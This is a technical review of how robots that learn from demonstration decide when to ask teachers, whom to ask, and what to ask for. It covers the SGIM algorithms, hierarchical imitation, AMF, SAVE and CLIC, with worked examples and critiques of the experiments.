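In the fishing experiment, Nguyen and Oudeyer also tested the value of a demonstration's results. They made the space of possible goals 10,000 times larger than the area the float could reach. The robot that explored alone scattered its goals over the whole space and became less accurate. The robot using SGIM-D remained accurate, setting its goals around the reachable area because the demonstrations had shown where it was.

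The researchers compared the 127 human demonstrations with two sets produced by robots that had already learned the task, to find out whether the form of the movements mattered. The learner could reproduce the robots' movements exactly but not the person's. When it only watched, it learned more from the robots. SGIM-D learned best from the person, but only slightly better than from the more carefully selected robot set. The person's movements all had much the same shape, stretched or shrunk to reach different places, while the robots' movements looked disorganised. A robot that starts from similar movements can more easily work out the ones in between. The person was one of the researchers, so other people's demonstrations may not be as regular.

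### Which teacher to ask, and when to stop asking

SGIM-ACTS explored alone more and more as it learned. At the beginning it knew few useful movements, so a single demonstration could bring a large improvement. Later it had examples close to most outcomes and could refine them without help. Its scoring also penalized asking the teacher, so when a demonstration and solo practice brought equal progress, solo practice received twice the score. Demonstrations could still help late in learning, but no longer enough to outweigh this penalty.

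In other tasks, the robot may need more help later on. In Nguyen and Oudeyer's 2012 experiment with two teachers, the robot had to send a puck to any point along the far edge of a simulated air-hockey table. Teacher 1 could demonstrate shots to three-quarters of the edge, and teacher 2 could demonstrate shots to the remaining quarter, which was behind an obstacle. The robot made fewer requests after the first phase but more in the second half, when it was making less progress by practising alone. It asked teacher 1 more often overall. Requests to teacher 2 peaked slightly after about 6,500 of the 10,000 movements, around the time the error stopped falling. Nguyen and Oudeyer take this as a sign that the robot had mastered the easy shots and turned to the area behind the obstacle, though they say more runs would be needed to confirm the effect.

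Progress measures how much a teacher has helped this particular robot, not how well the teacher performs. Nguyen mentions an alternative by Liu and colleagues that compares the estimated value of each teacher's policy. Teachers 2 and 3 perform equally well at placing, so this comparison alone would not give the robot a reason to avoid copying teacher 3. However, a progress score depends on what the robot already knows, so an excellent teacher scores zero if the robot has nothing left to learn from them.

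### What the robot specifies when it asks

Nguyen and Oudeyer give conflicting accounts of how the teachers in the throwing experiment choose a demonstration. In some passages, the robot names a goal and the teacher returns the demonstration closest to it, but in the description of the teachers, they pick one at random. *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2013) offers a way to reconcile the two, in which the teacher gives the nearest demonstration for mimicry and a random one for emulation.

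If that is right, the robot requests a specific outcome only when it intends to copy the movement. When it intends to pursue the result, it chooses the teacher but not which result it sees. An emulation request is less active than it first appears, because the robot's chosen goal has no effect on the demonstration it receives. The robot still has some influence, because each teacher has only one skill. If it asks teacher 2, it will always see the ball placed somewhere, even though it can't choose the angle. If a teacher could both throw and place, a random reply might demonstrate the wrong skill.

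### Counting demonstrations instead of movements

The learning curves for SGIM-ACTS plot error against the number of movements the robot has made. They indicate that it used its own practice time well, but they don't measure how much work it gave the teachers. Nguyen and Oudeyer report how often the robot chose each strategy, but not the total number of demonstrations or how often the robots with a single social strategy received a demonstration. The experiment therefore cannot show that choosing between movement and result reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs.

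The fishing experiment with SGIM-IM in Nguyen and Oudeyer's *Interactive Learning Gives the Tempo to an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner* (2012) comes closer. The robot chose when to ask for a demonstration but not which one it saw, because the human demonstrations came in random order. All the robots made 5,000 movements.

| When demonstrations arrived | Number of demonstrations | Error |
|---|---|---|
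| Never | 0 | Highest of the four |
| Every 80 movements | 61 | Slightly lower |
| When the robot asked | 52 on average | Lower still |
| Every 30 movements | 162 | Lowest |

The robot that chose its own timing used about 15% fewer demonstrations than the one on the sparser schedule and did better. It asked mostly at the beginning, when the demonstrations showed it how to cast the float away from the spot where most random movements drop it. The robot on the more frequent schedule still did best, so good timing did not make up for having a third as many demonstrations.

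The evidence for the 15% saving is weak. Nguyen and Oudeyer report $p < 0.5$ for the difference in error, which as printed is no evidence, though they probably meant 0.05. The progress rule may also explain only part of the saving. The software asks for a demonstration in at least 10% of episodes, however little the demonstrations help. Episodes in the experiment lasted about 5 movements with a teacher and 15 alone, so this minimum would account for about 36 of the 52 requests.

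In a version of the air-hockey game with one teacher, the best fixed schedule provided a demonstration every 10 movements and the worst every 100. SGIM-IM performed nearly as well as the best schedule without anyone having to find the right interval. The designer still had to set the penalty on each demonstration, which was 100 for air hockey and 2 for fishing.

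## Asking how to divide a task into subtasks

The ball-throwing arm could reach every goal with a single movement, but moving a cup takes at least two, because the robot has to reach the cup before carrying it. A teacher could demonstrate the whole sequence, but a robot that can already reach any point on the table only needs to know which points to reach and in what order. Nguyen sees this reuse of simple skills as a way to reduce teachers' work, since the data a robot needs from them otherwise grows with the number of tasks.

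*Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy* (Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents a learner that can ask a teacher how to divide a task into subtasks. Its algorithm, SGIM-PB (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Procedure Babbling), extends SGIM-ACTS. In each episode, the robot picks a goal and does one of four things: experiment with movements, experiment with ways of dividing the task, ask a teacher for a movement, or ask a teacher for a way to divide the task.

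### Replacing one outcome with two simpler ones

A decomposition is an ordered pair of outcomes. If $P$ is the robot's rule for dividing tasks and $L$ is its inverse model, which gives a movement for a desired outcome, then

$$P(\omega_g) = (\omega_1, \omega_2) \quad\text{gives}\quad L(\omega_g) = \big(L(\omega_1),\, L(\omega_2)\big).$$

Suppose a disc lies at $(x_0, y_0)$ and the robot has to move it to $(x_1, y_1)$. The robot divides this task into touching $(x_0, y_0)$ and then touching $(x_1, y_1)$. It already knows a movement for each touch, so it performs one after the other. It can also divide subtasks further. To move two discs, it divides the task into moving each disc, then divides each of those subtasks into two touches, which makes four movements.

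The robot can join movements like this because it stores the arm's final pose as part of each movement. Each movement has 14 parameters, a final angle and a shape value for each of the seven joints. The arm's path depends on where it starts, but it always ends in the same pose, so a movement learned from the rest position also works as the second half of a sequence.

Decomposition also makes the search much smaller. A robot that searches for four movements directly has to find 56 numbers, whereas the target positions of two discs are only four numbers. To discourage needlessly long solutions, SGIM-PB multiplies the error of a sequence of $n$ movements by $1.2^n$. The robot therefore prefers a four-movement solution to a two-movement one only if its error is more than about 31% lower.

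### Two discs and a sound

Duminy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the right arm of Yumi, an industrial robot, in front of an interactive table with two virtual discs. The arm picks up a disc by touching it and puts it down at the next point it touches. Once the arm has moved both discs, the table emits a sound. The sound's frequency depends on how far the first disc is from the nearest corner, its loudness on the distance between the discs, and its rhythm on the direction from one disc to the other. On the real robot, the arm could also prolong the sound by touching the table again.

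| Task | Intended decomposition | Movements | Stored movement demonstrations, simulation | Stored movement demonstrations, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point | None | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Move the first disc | Touch the disc, touch the target | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Move the second disc | Touch the disc, touch the target | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Move both discs | Move one, then the other | 4 | 73, shared with the next task | 32 |
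| Make a chosen sound | Move one disc, then the other | 4 | Shared with the previous task | 7 |
| Prolong a chosen sound | Make the sound, touch a point | 5 | Task not included | None |

SGIM-PB could ask for movements only from the teacher who touched points. It could ask how to divide a task into subtasks for moving discs and making sounds. The main comparison was with SGIM-ACTS, which could ask for movements for all these tasks but could not combine subtasks. Neither learner had a teacher for prolonging a sound.

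In simulation, each algorithm had ten runs of 25,000 attempts, and each run took about a week. Duminy and colleagues measured error as the distance from each of 19,200 test goals to the nearest outcome the robot had produced during learning. SGIM-PB overtook SGIM-ACTS after 2,000 attempts and finished with the lowest error. Its advantage was especially large for moving both discs. Both algorithms also learned more than they were shown, getting closer to the test goals than the stored movement demonstrations did.

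In simulation, the decomposition teachers had an advantage because they calculated an answer for exactly the goal the robot requested, while the movement teachers could only return the nearest of their stored demonstrations. Duminy and colleagues removed this advantage on the real robot by giving each decomposition teacher as many examples as the matching movement teacher, for the same outcomes. SGIM-PB still moved ahead after 1,000 attempts, and its lead was larger for the more complex tasks. But each algorithm ran only once on the real robot, because 20,000 attempts took a month, so chance may account for some of the difference.

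### Requests for simple and compound tasks

As in SGIM-ACTS, the robot divides its recent progress by the cost of each strategy. In the simulation, the cost was 1 for exploring alone, 5 for requesting a decomposition and 10 for requesting a movement. Requesting a movement therefore had to bring twice as much progress as requesting a decomposition for the robot to rate them equally.

For touching points, the simulated robot experimented with its own movements five times as often as it asked the teacher. Requests made up a larger share of its work on compound tasks, and it asked most often how to divide the task of moving both discs. It usually asked the right teacher. The real robot also asked the sound teacher for help with moving both discs, but this mistake was harmless because the sound task divides into the same subtasks.

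No teacher offered the robot both a movement and a decomposition for the same compound task, so it could not choose freely between the two kinds of request. Its solo practice is better evidence of which suits each kind of task, because there it could explore either for any goal. It mostly explored movements for touching points and moving a single disc, and decompositions for moving both discs and making sounds.

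For about the first 1,000 attempts in simulation, the robot mainly practised touching points on its own. It then shifted to moving both discs, stopped asking for movements and relied increasingly on decompositions it tried itself. The real robot also made most of its requests early. Its later behaviour was less orderly, and it went back to practising simple movements after about 13,000 attempts and again after about 17,000. Duminy and colleagues suggest that it may have needed to consolidate these movements before making further progress on harder tasks.

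### The query or the representation

Unlike SGIM-ACTS, SGIM-PB can represent a task as a pair of subtasks and can ask a teacher for such a pair. Comparisons with the other learners in the simulation only partly separate the effects of these two abilities.

| Learner | Can combine subtasks | Can request | Result on compound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | No | Nothing | Reached no goals |
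| IM-PB | Yes | Nothing | Reached no goals |
| SGIM-ACTS | No | Movements for every task | Reached goals, with a higher error than SGIM-PB |
| SGIM-PB | Yes | Movements for touching, decompositions for the rest | Lowest error |

IM-PB is SGIM-PB without teachers. Its failure shows that the representation alone was not enough. A random pair of touches moves a disc only if the first touch lands on it, so the robot probably had no early successes to learn from. IM-PB also lacked the demonstrations of touching, but all the learners became about equally good at touching, so the missing decompositions are the more likely cause of its failure.

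The results for prolonging a sound support the representation. On the real robot, SGIM-ACTS never managed to prolong a sound, while SGIM-PB discovered that it could do so by making a sound and then touching another point. SGIM-PB had no teacher for this task, so the benefit came from combining skills it already had, although earlier requests had helped it acquire them.

The missing baseline is a learner that can combine subtasks but request only movements. If it did as well as SGIM-PB, most of the gain over SGIM-ACTS would come from the representation. The gain would come from the decomposition queries if this learner did no better than SGIM-ACTS. Testing whether it matters that the robot chooses its queries would require another learner that receives the same number of decompositions, but at times and for goals it did not choose.

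An earlier experiment does not run this second test either. In *Strategic and interactive learning of a hierarchical set of tasks* (Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut, 2016), a humanoid robot learned to touch and draw on a tablet, but the teacher could demonstrate only single touches. A robot that chose when to ask did better than one that asked at regular intervals, but the one that asked at regular intervals never explored on its own, so the two differed in more than the timing of their requests.

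### Reusing decompositions with the other arm

A decomposition contains positions on the table and no joint angles, so it also suits a robot with a different body. When Duminy and colleagues switched the simulation to Yumi's left arm, they had to replace the demonstrations of touching but could keep all the decomposition teachers. Decompositions avoid the correspondence problem that made the ball-throwing robot copy teacher 3 poorly, provided the new body can carry out the subtasks.

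One group of left-arm robots also received every decomposition that a right-arm robot had tried in 25,000 attempts. Apart from a small advantage in the first 500 attempts, these robots learned no faster than those without the extra data. They picked up some of the right-arm robot's bad habits, such as moving both discs when the goal involved only one.

Duminy and colleagues conclude that active requests are better than a batch of data supplied at the start. However, the robots given the batch could also ask every teacher for help. The experiment therefore shows that the batch added little to active requests, but not how well a robot would learn from the batch alone. The batch also contained another learner's failed experiments, which a human teacher would not normally pass on.

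### Asking what the teacher was trying to do

A learner may already have recordings of a task that don't show the purpose of each step. A taxi driver who turns left, for example, may be going to a passenger or to a petrol station. Hamidi, Tadepalli and colleagues (2015), in *Active Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Policies*, designed a learner that asks about such ambiguities. It is given the names of the possible subtasks and when each one ends, but not when each one starts or which subtasks belong to which larger task.

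The learner picks a moment in a recording and asks whether the expert was pursuing a particular subtask at that point. The expert only has to answer yes or no. The learner samples 70 possible explanations of the recording and chooses the question whose answer is hardest to predict from them. An ideal question halves the number of explanations, as in the search for a switching point, so six such questions would be enough to identify the right one among 64 equally likely explanations.

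The learner also chooses which recording to ask about. For a demonstration $d$, the score is

$$\frac{-\log p(d)}{H(d)},$$

where $p(d)$ is the probability that the current model would produce the demonstration and $H(d)$ is the entropy of its possible explanations. The numerator is high if the demonstration is surprising, so the learner can gain a lot from it. The denominator is roughly proportional to the number of questions the learner will need to ask. Suppose one recording has a surprise of 20 bits and an entropy of 10, and another has a surprise of 12 and an entropy of 3. They score 2 and 4, so the learner picks the second, even though it is less surprising.

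Hamidi and colleagues tested the rule in five simulated domains, including written subtraction, furniture assembly and a taxi that must refuel. In all five, choosing the most ambiguous recording did worse than choosing at random, because those recordings took many questions to explain. Choosing by the new score gave the best accuracy for a given number of questions, with one possible exception in a strategy game. By the end, many recordings needed only one or two answers.

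This evidence is about choosing recordings, since every method compared chose its questions about a recording in the same way. Hamidi and colleagues also compared their learner with one that ignored subtasks. In the taxi and strategy games, their learner needed far fewer recordings to reach its goals, but it also asked the expert yes-or-no questions, which the other learner didn't. How much total effort it saves depends on how long a demonstration takes compared with answering a question.

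### Asking for actions only where a subtask fails

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, measured the cost of answers at different levels. Their learner has to cross a maze of 16 rooms without stepping into lava. A high-level policy chooses the next room, and low-level policies choose each step. Their version of DAgger asks for help in stages:

1. The learner attempts the whole maze, and the expert checks only whether it succeeded.
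2. If it failed, the expert names the correct next room at each point where the learner chose one.
3. The expert then checks the learner's subtasks in order, for as long as its choices of room were correct.
4. If the learner chose the right room but failed to get there, the expert labels the individual steps of that subtask.

The expert does not label steps for subtasks the learner has mastered, or for routes it should never have taken. Suppose a run has $m$ subtasks of $k$ steps each, a label costs 1 per choice or step, and checking a subtask also costs 1. Leaving aside the check of the whole run, the worst-case cost of this method, relative to labelling every step, is at most

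$$\frac{m + m + k}{mk}.$$

The ratio is 30% with ten subtasks of ten steps and 50% with ten subtasks of five steps, which is closer to the maze. In the experiments, the learner reached a success rate of almost 100% in fewer than 1,000 episodes and needed only a fraction of the step labels that ordinary DAgger used. It requested most of its step labels early and later asked mainly about rooms.

The expert may not need to supply any low-level actions. For the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Le and colleagues divided the first room into four subgoals, such as fetching a key, and let the learner practise each by trial and error. Someone who knows the order of the subgoals can teach the learner without being able to play the game.

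*Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Niu and Gu, 2020) tested a similar division of labour with five people. A simulated four-legged robot had already learned to walk to nearby points by trial and error. The participants used a mouse to show it the next point on its way through a maze, for 100 episodes with each of three methods. One method was plain DAgger. Another, the only one in which the learner chose what to ask about, started each episode where several copies of the policy disagreed most, much like the committee vote in RAIL-DA. It did worse than plain DAgger and required more effort from the participants.

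The third method did best, with a success rate above 60% by the end, and participants found it less tiring. It only filters the answers, although Niu and Gu call it active learning. After a failed episode, it deletes the answer given $t$ decisions before the end with probability $e^{-t}$. It therefore always deletes the last answer, and deletes fewer than 1.6 answers per failed episode on average. Up to a success rate of 50%, plain DAgger needed fewer answers from the participants, and the filter saved effort only at higher success rates.

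### Language models as a source of subtasks

Robots can now ask a language model, instead of a person, to divide a task into subtasks. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), a vision-language model receives an image and a description of the scene, names the next subtask and then sets the parameters of the movement. The system learns nothing from the answer that would let it avoid asking again. *CycleVLA* (2026) uses a language model to divide recordings into subtasks and estimate when each begins and ends, which Hamidi's expert did by answering questions.

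The planner in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) is closer to SGIM-PB because it keeps what it learns. It asks ChatGPT to decompose a task only when none of its own rules apply, then turns the answer into a general rule for similar tasks. Learning these rules reduced calls to ChatGPT in two test domains, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before.

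A sensible list of subtasks is of little use if the robot cannot carry them out. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) illustrates this with a study of 18 people who worked with a robot on tasks such as packing a gift box. The steps were already settled, and the robot and the person had to agree on who would do each one. The paper's system, MICoBot, took the robot's abilities into account and completed 78% of the tasks. A system that relied on a language model alone completed 28% ($p$ = 0.007) and often failed because it assigned the robot steps that the robot could not perform. SGIM-PB avoids much of this problem by trying out each decomposition and keeping those that bring it close to its goal.

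A robot that works with people also has to decide at which level to ask. *PACT* (2026) trains one policy to decide whether to ask about the person's overall goal and another to decide whether to ask about the specific task. A correct decision not to ask earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1. A necessary question earns $1-c$, and an unnecessary one costs $c$. If $p$ is the probability that a question is necessary, asking is worth $p-c$ on average and staying silent is worth $1-2p$. The robot should therefore ask when

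$$p > \frac{1+c}{3}.$$

With a cost of 0.2, the robot should ask once the probability exceeds 40%. The rule uses the same penalty for a missed question at both levels, even though a robot that misunderstands the overall goal may waste a whole sequence of subtasks it carried out correctly.

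## Choosing which task to have demonstrated

The arm that learned to move discs and make sounds began with no training, but a household robot is more likely to come with a policy that already handles some chores and fails at others. Its owner may be willing to give only a few more demonstrations. *Active Fine-Tuning of Multi-Task Policies* (Bagatella, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) studies how such a robot should choose which tasks to have demonstrated. In each query the robot names a task, such as opening the microwave, and the teacher demonstrates it. The robot knows which tasks it will have to perform, but not which ones its earlier training covered, because developers rarely publish the large datasets used to train such policies.

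### The demonstration with the largest information gain

Their algorithm, AMF (Active Multi-task Fine-tuning), requests the task whose demonstration should reveal most about how an expert would act across all the tasks the robot needs:

$$c_n = \arg\max_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} I\big(\pi(s_t,c);\ \tau(c') \,\big|\, D\big).$$

The robot might request task $c'$, and $\tau(c')$ is the demonstration it would receive, which lasts $H$ steps. $D$ contains all the demonstrations so far. The robot will have to perform task $c$ later, and $s_t$ is a state an expert would pass through while performing it. The robot does not know the expert's action $\pi(s_t,c)$ in that state, so it treats the action as random. The information gain $I$ is the action's current entropy minus its expected entropy once the robot has seen $\tau(c')$. The sum adds these gains over a whole movement, and the expectation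 $\mathbb{E}$ averages them over the tasks the robot needs, weighted by their importance, and over the movements it might see.

The current entropy is the same whichever task the robot requests, so the robot only has to find the request that would leave the least entropy afterwards. *Missing Bridges* (2026), which uses AMF as a baseline, describes the rule this way.

A simpler rule would request a demonstration of the task the robot is most uncertain about. AMF can choose a different task because it also counts how much a demonstration of one task may help with others.

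### From information to variance

The gain is easy to compute if the policy is a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Maeda and colleagues used to put error bars on a reaching movement. Let $x$ be a state together with a task, and let $X$ be the list of such pairs in the demonstrations. The remaining variance of the expert's action at $x$ is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\big[k(X,X)+\sigma^2\mathbf{1}\big]^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

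The kernel $k$ specifies how closely the actions in two situations should be related, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the teacher's actions, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. Entropy depends only on the logarithm of the variance, so a demonstration that lowers the variance from $v$ to $v'$ provides $\tfrac12\log_2(v/v')$ bits of information.

Suppose a robot has to reach three targets in a row, each with a single action. All three actions have a variance of 1, and so does the teacher's noise. The kernel is 0.8 between neighbouring targets and 0.4 between the two at the ends. A demonstration for the middle target reduces the variance of that target's action to $1 - 1^2/2 = 0.5$ and that of each neighbour's to $1 - 0.8^2/2 = 0.68$. The total gain is 0.50 + 0.28 + 0.28, or 1.06 bits. A demonstration for an end target gains only 0.84 bits, because it barely reduces the variance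 at the other end. AMF would therefore request the middle target, although all three actions start out equally uncertain.

Like Maeda's error bars, the variance doesn't depend on which actions the teacher shows, so the robot can calculate it before anyone moves. But it does need to know which states the demonstration would pass through. AMF estimates them from the $m$ demonstrations it has already stored, giving each one a weight for the task under consideration:

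$$w(\tau,c) = \frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,c)}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t,c_i)}.$$

The weight is high if the current policy would probably take the actions in demonstration $\tau$ when pursuing task $c$. The environment's physics affects the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out, so the robot needs no simulator. The weights are not very informative for a task the robot has never seen. When there are only a few tasks, AMF therefore begins with one demonstration of each. In the experiments, the weights became informative within a few rounds.

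A neural network has no such variance formula. Bagatella and colleagues build a substitute from the gradient of the training loss, which shows how the network's parameters would have to change to reduce its error in one situation. If two situations have similar gradients, training on one also changes the network's behaviour in the other. The inner product of the two gradients can therefore replace the kernel, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. Their printed formula for this case picks the task that *minimises* the term subtracted from $k(x,x)$, which would leave the most variance. They presumably mean the task that maximises it, since the goal in the text and all the other formulas is to reduce uncertainty.

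### What the convergence guarantee covers

Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot's performance after $n$ demonstrations falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{\gamma_{Hn}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\gamma_{Hn}$ is the most that any $Hn$ observed actions could reveal about the expert's policy. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, apart from bounded noise, and that similar situations call for similar actions. Small changes in state or action must have small effects on what happens next and on the reward. The largest gain available must also never increase from one round to the next, which rules out tasks that become informative only after the robot has learned others.

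The gap shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ grows logarithmically, as it does for linear kernels. In that case, a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce the bound by a factor of five or six. To guarantee convergence, it is not enough for $\gamma$ to grow more slowly than the number of samples $n$, contrary to the summary of the theorem. If $\gamma$ grew as $n^{0.6}$, for example, the bound would get larger with more data.

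The constant is also inversely proportional to the smallest probability that a demonstration passes through any particular state. With infinitely many possible states, that minimum is zero, so the constant has no finite value. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind AMF better than it supports any particular number of demonstrations. It also doesn't compare AMF with requesting tasks at random, so only experiments can show whether choosing tasks saves demonstrations.

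### Why uneven earlier data make the choice matter

For example, a robot has four unrelated tasks to learn, each with one unknown action. Each action has a variance of 1 before any demonstration, and the teacher's noise again has a variance of 1, so $k$ demonstrations of a task leave a variance of $1/(1+k)$. The robot has already had twelve demonstrations.

| Earlier data | Task | Variance left | Gain from one more demonstration |
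|---|---|---|---|
| Even: three of each task | Any of the four | 1/4 | 0.16 bits |
| Uneven: six each of two tasks | Either covered task | 1/7 | 0.10 bits |
| Uneven: six each of two tasks | Either missing task | 1 | 0.50 bits |

If the earlier data cover the tasks evenly, every request is equally useful, and AMF would request each task once over the next four demonstrations, just as equal allocation would. If the data are uneven, AMF would request only the two missing tasks, twice each. Equal allocation would need eight demonstrations to provide two for each of those tasks.

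The experiments follow this pattern. In the simplest one, a point mass starts at the centre of a circle and has to reach 12 targets on the rim. Bagatella and colleagues gave the learner 12 noisy demonstrations and then let it request 40 more. When the first 12 covered every target once, AMF improved only slightly faster than uniform random choice. Its advantage grew as the first 12 covered fewer targets. In a variant with 50 earlier demonstrations, all for the upper half of the circle, AMF favoured targets in the lower half, where demonstrations also improved performance the most.

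The tests with neural networks used two simulated robot arms. The arm in Metaworld had four tasks (moving a cup to either of two places, and opening or closing a tap), and the one in FrankaKitchen had five, including turning a knob and opening a microwave. The robot first learned from about 15 demonstrations, which covered either all the tasks evenly or only about half of them, and then received 20 more. AMF did clearly better than uniform sampling when the first demonstrations had left out tasks, and about as well when they had covered all the tasks evenly. This held whether the policy received exact positions or camera images. To limit catastrophic forgetting, AMF blends the new policy's actions with those of a frozen copy of the old one, and Bagatella and colleagues also tested uniform sampling with the same blending.

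Robomimic was a harder test, with four tasks that required precision and took up to 700 steps, demonstrations by skilled people, and a larger type of policy. The results were similar, although the robot had far fewer decisions to make because each query returned 20 demonstrations of the chosen task.

AMF's benefit seems to come from requesting tasks that the earlier data covered least. Bagatella and colleagues told a competing method how many earlier demonstrations each task had, and had it always request the task with the fewest. AMF did as well without seeing the counts. On these benchmarks, a policy's developer who had kept good records could therefore have done without AMF. But counting doesn't help a buyer who lacks those records, or when the tasks form a continuous range. It also treats all tasks as equally hard. In Metaworld, AMF requested demonstrations of closing the tap more often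 than of opening it, even though the earlier data had covered both about equally.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate mattered too. Replacing the loss gradients with the network's last-layer features, or with an estimate made by randomly switching off parts of the network, generally led to worse policies. The version that switched off parts of the network also requested the most uncertain task instead of the most informative one, so this difference in how it chose tasks may partly explain its worse results.

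### Large policies need a better estimate of uncertainty

With Octo, a publicly available policy trained on a large collection of real robot data, AMF showed no clear gain over uniform sampling. Octo's training data already covered most of the test tasks. The new demonstrations were also Octo's own successful runs, so Octo may have had little to learn from them.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, later found little difference between AMF and random requests on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks. The earlier training data included only three of these tasks, along with 30 from related sets, so the small difference cannot be due to even coverage. For a VLA called SmolVLA, the area under the learning curve, roughly the average success rate during training, was 45.6% with AMF and 44.6% with random requests.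 For a larger policy, FastWAM, it was 55.6% and 54.2%. With only three runs per method, these differences could easily be chance. Bagatella is an author of both papers, and the later one concludes that AMF does not scale well to such policies.

Their replacement, SAVE, drops the calculation of how one task would inform another. It trains two copies of the policy on the same data in different random orders. Policies of this type generate an action by moving a random starting point, step by step, towards a suitable movement. SAVE measures how far the two copies disagree about the direction of each step. It averages this disagreement over possible starting situations to get an uncertainty $U_k$ for each task $k$, then requests the task with probability

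$$p_k = \frac{U_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j U_j^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, a task that is twice as uncertain as another is four times as likely to be chosen. If SAVE always requested the most uncertain task, the whole batch of five or ten demonstrations would go to that task, even if the first two were enough. Once SAVE has picked a task, it requests a demonstration from the starting situation with the most disagreement.

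SAVE raised the scores for the two policies to 52.3% and 61.1%. With SmolVLA, the success rate over the last three rounds was 11.1 percentage points higher than when the method drew tasks at random, but only 3.4 points higher than when it drew starting situations at random. Choosing the task therefore mattered more here than choosing the starting situation. On a real arm with three tasks, including stacking bowls and putting a brick in a drawer, SAVE reached 47% average success after 150 demonstrations, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The best competing method reached 39%, but Römer and colleagues did not run AMF on the arm.

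The robot can therefore benefit from choosing tasks when its demonstrations cover them unevenly, but only if its uncertainty estimate shows which tasks are missing. SAVE's estimate did this better than AMF's gradients on these policies, although SAVE ignores the links between tasks that AMF was designed to use.

### Requesting a goal or practising alone

*Combining Social and Intrinsically-Motivated Learning for Multi-Task Robot Skill Acquisition* (Kulak and Calinon, 2023) applies a related rule to goals that form a continuous range. A simulated seven-joint arm has to bring a can to any point in a rectangle. It can place the can at the nearer points but has to throw it to the farther ones. The robot can request a demonstration for a goal it chooses or try a movement by itself.

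The method requests the goal where the epistemic part of the uncertainty about the movement has the highest entropy, using the same separation of uncertainties as Kulak's earlier work on pouring. Expected reduction enters only when the robot decides between asking and practising. Let $E(W)$ be the epistemic entropy about the robot's movement, averaged over all goals, given the recorded movements $W$. The expected value of a new movement $w$ is

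$$E(W) - E(W \cup \{w\}).$$

To estimate the reduction in average entropy, the robot predicts the most likely result of its best request, adds that prediction to its data, refits the model and recalculates the average entropy. It does the same for its best practice movement, then picks the option with the larger reduction. This method is similar to AMF because it counts the effect on every goal. The robot skips this step when it chooses a goal, so it would rate the three targets in the earlier example equally.

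In each of 20 repetitions, the robot started with two demonstrations and made 20 requests. Its average miss was about 30% smaller than when goals were chosen at random. Requesting the goal least like the previous ones did worse than random choice, which fits the earlier criticism of distance rules.

When the robot could also practise, it asked for demonstrations almost every time at first, then asked and practised about equally often. It did about as well as a robot that only asked, with 36% fewer demonstrations. Most of this saving seems to come from practising at all, because a robot that practised equally often but at random times did worse only near the beginning.

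Unlike SGIM-ACTS, Kulak and Calinon's robot does not need to measure its success, so it avoids many physical movements. However, it also cannot directly detect when it cannot achieve a goal.

### Following progress instead of uncertainty

*CLIC* (Fournier, Colas and colleagues, 2019) uses progress to find out what a simulated learner is able to learn. The learner shares a grid world containing six objects with another agent, called Bob. To change an object, the learner must visit certain squares in the right order. Bob manipulates objects for his own purposes while the learner watches. The learner chooses which object to practise with and which of Bob's actions to imitate, but it cannot ask him for anything, so this is not active imitation learning in the full sense.

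Let $C_k(i)$ be the learner's success rate over its latest 100 attempts with object $i$, and $C_{k-100}(i)$ the rate over the 100 before that. The learning progress is the absolute difference between them, and the learner selects object $i$ out of $N$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{0.2}{N} + 0.8\,\frac{\mathrm{LP}_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{LP}_j}.$$

If only one of the six objects brings progress, the learner picks it 83% of the time and each of the others about 3% of the time. If it chose at random, it would pick each object 17% of the time.

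Selection by progress again helped only under some conditions. It was no better than random selection when the learner could control all six objects and they were equally difficult. It helped when the learner could control only three, and helped more when it could control only one. It also helped when mastering one object was a step towards the next, because the learner stopped imitating what it could already do. CLIC benefits from differences in what the robot can still learn, whereas AMF relies on differences in what it has already seen.

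### Impossible tasks and noisy teachers

Suppose one of the four tasks in the earlier example requires lifting a pan that is too heavy for the robot. AMF never checks whether the robot succeeds, so it requests this task as often as any other with the same variance. Each demonstration lowers the variance even though the robot still can't lift the pan. AMF doesn't get stuck on the task, but in the long run it wastes a quarter of the teacher's work. Kulak and Calinon's rule has the same weakness, because a demonstration reduces its uncertainty whether or not the robot can perform the movement. In CLIC, the success rate would stay at zero, so the learner would soon choose the task only occasionally, at random.

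A rule based on failure alone does much worse. Fu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Multitask DAgger*, found that if one task stayed at zero success while the others passed 50%, almost all new data went to the failing task. They now rank the tasks and use the ranks to set each task's share of new data. In its plain form, their formula gives the top-ranked task at most 2.7 times as much as the bottom one. This limits the waste, but an impossible task still gets the largest share. Their alternative is to base the shares on the drop in training loss, but the loss can fall because the network predicts the teacher's actions better, even if those actions will never work for this robot.

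Progress rules have the opposite weakness. A learner may make no progress on a difficult task for a long time and then improve quickly, and until then the task looks just like an impossible one. Chance variation can also look like progress. If an object responds half the time whatever the learner does, the success rates in two successive sets of 100 attempts will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, and CLIC would count that difference as learning.

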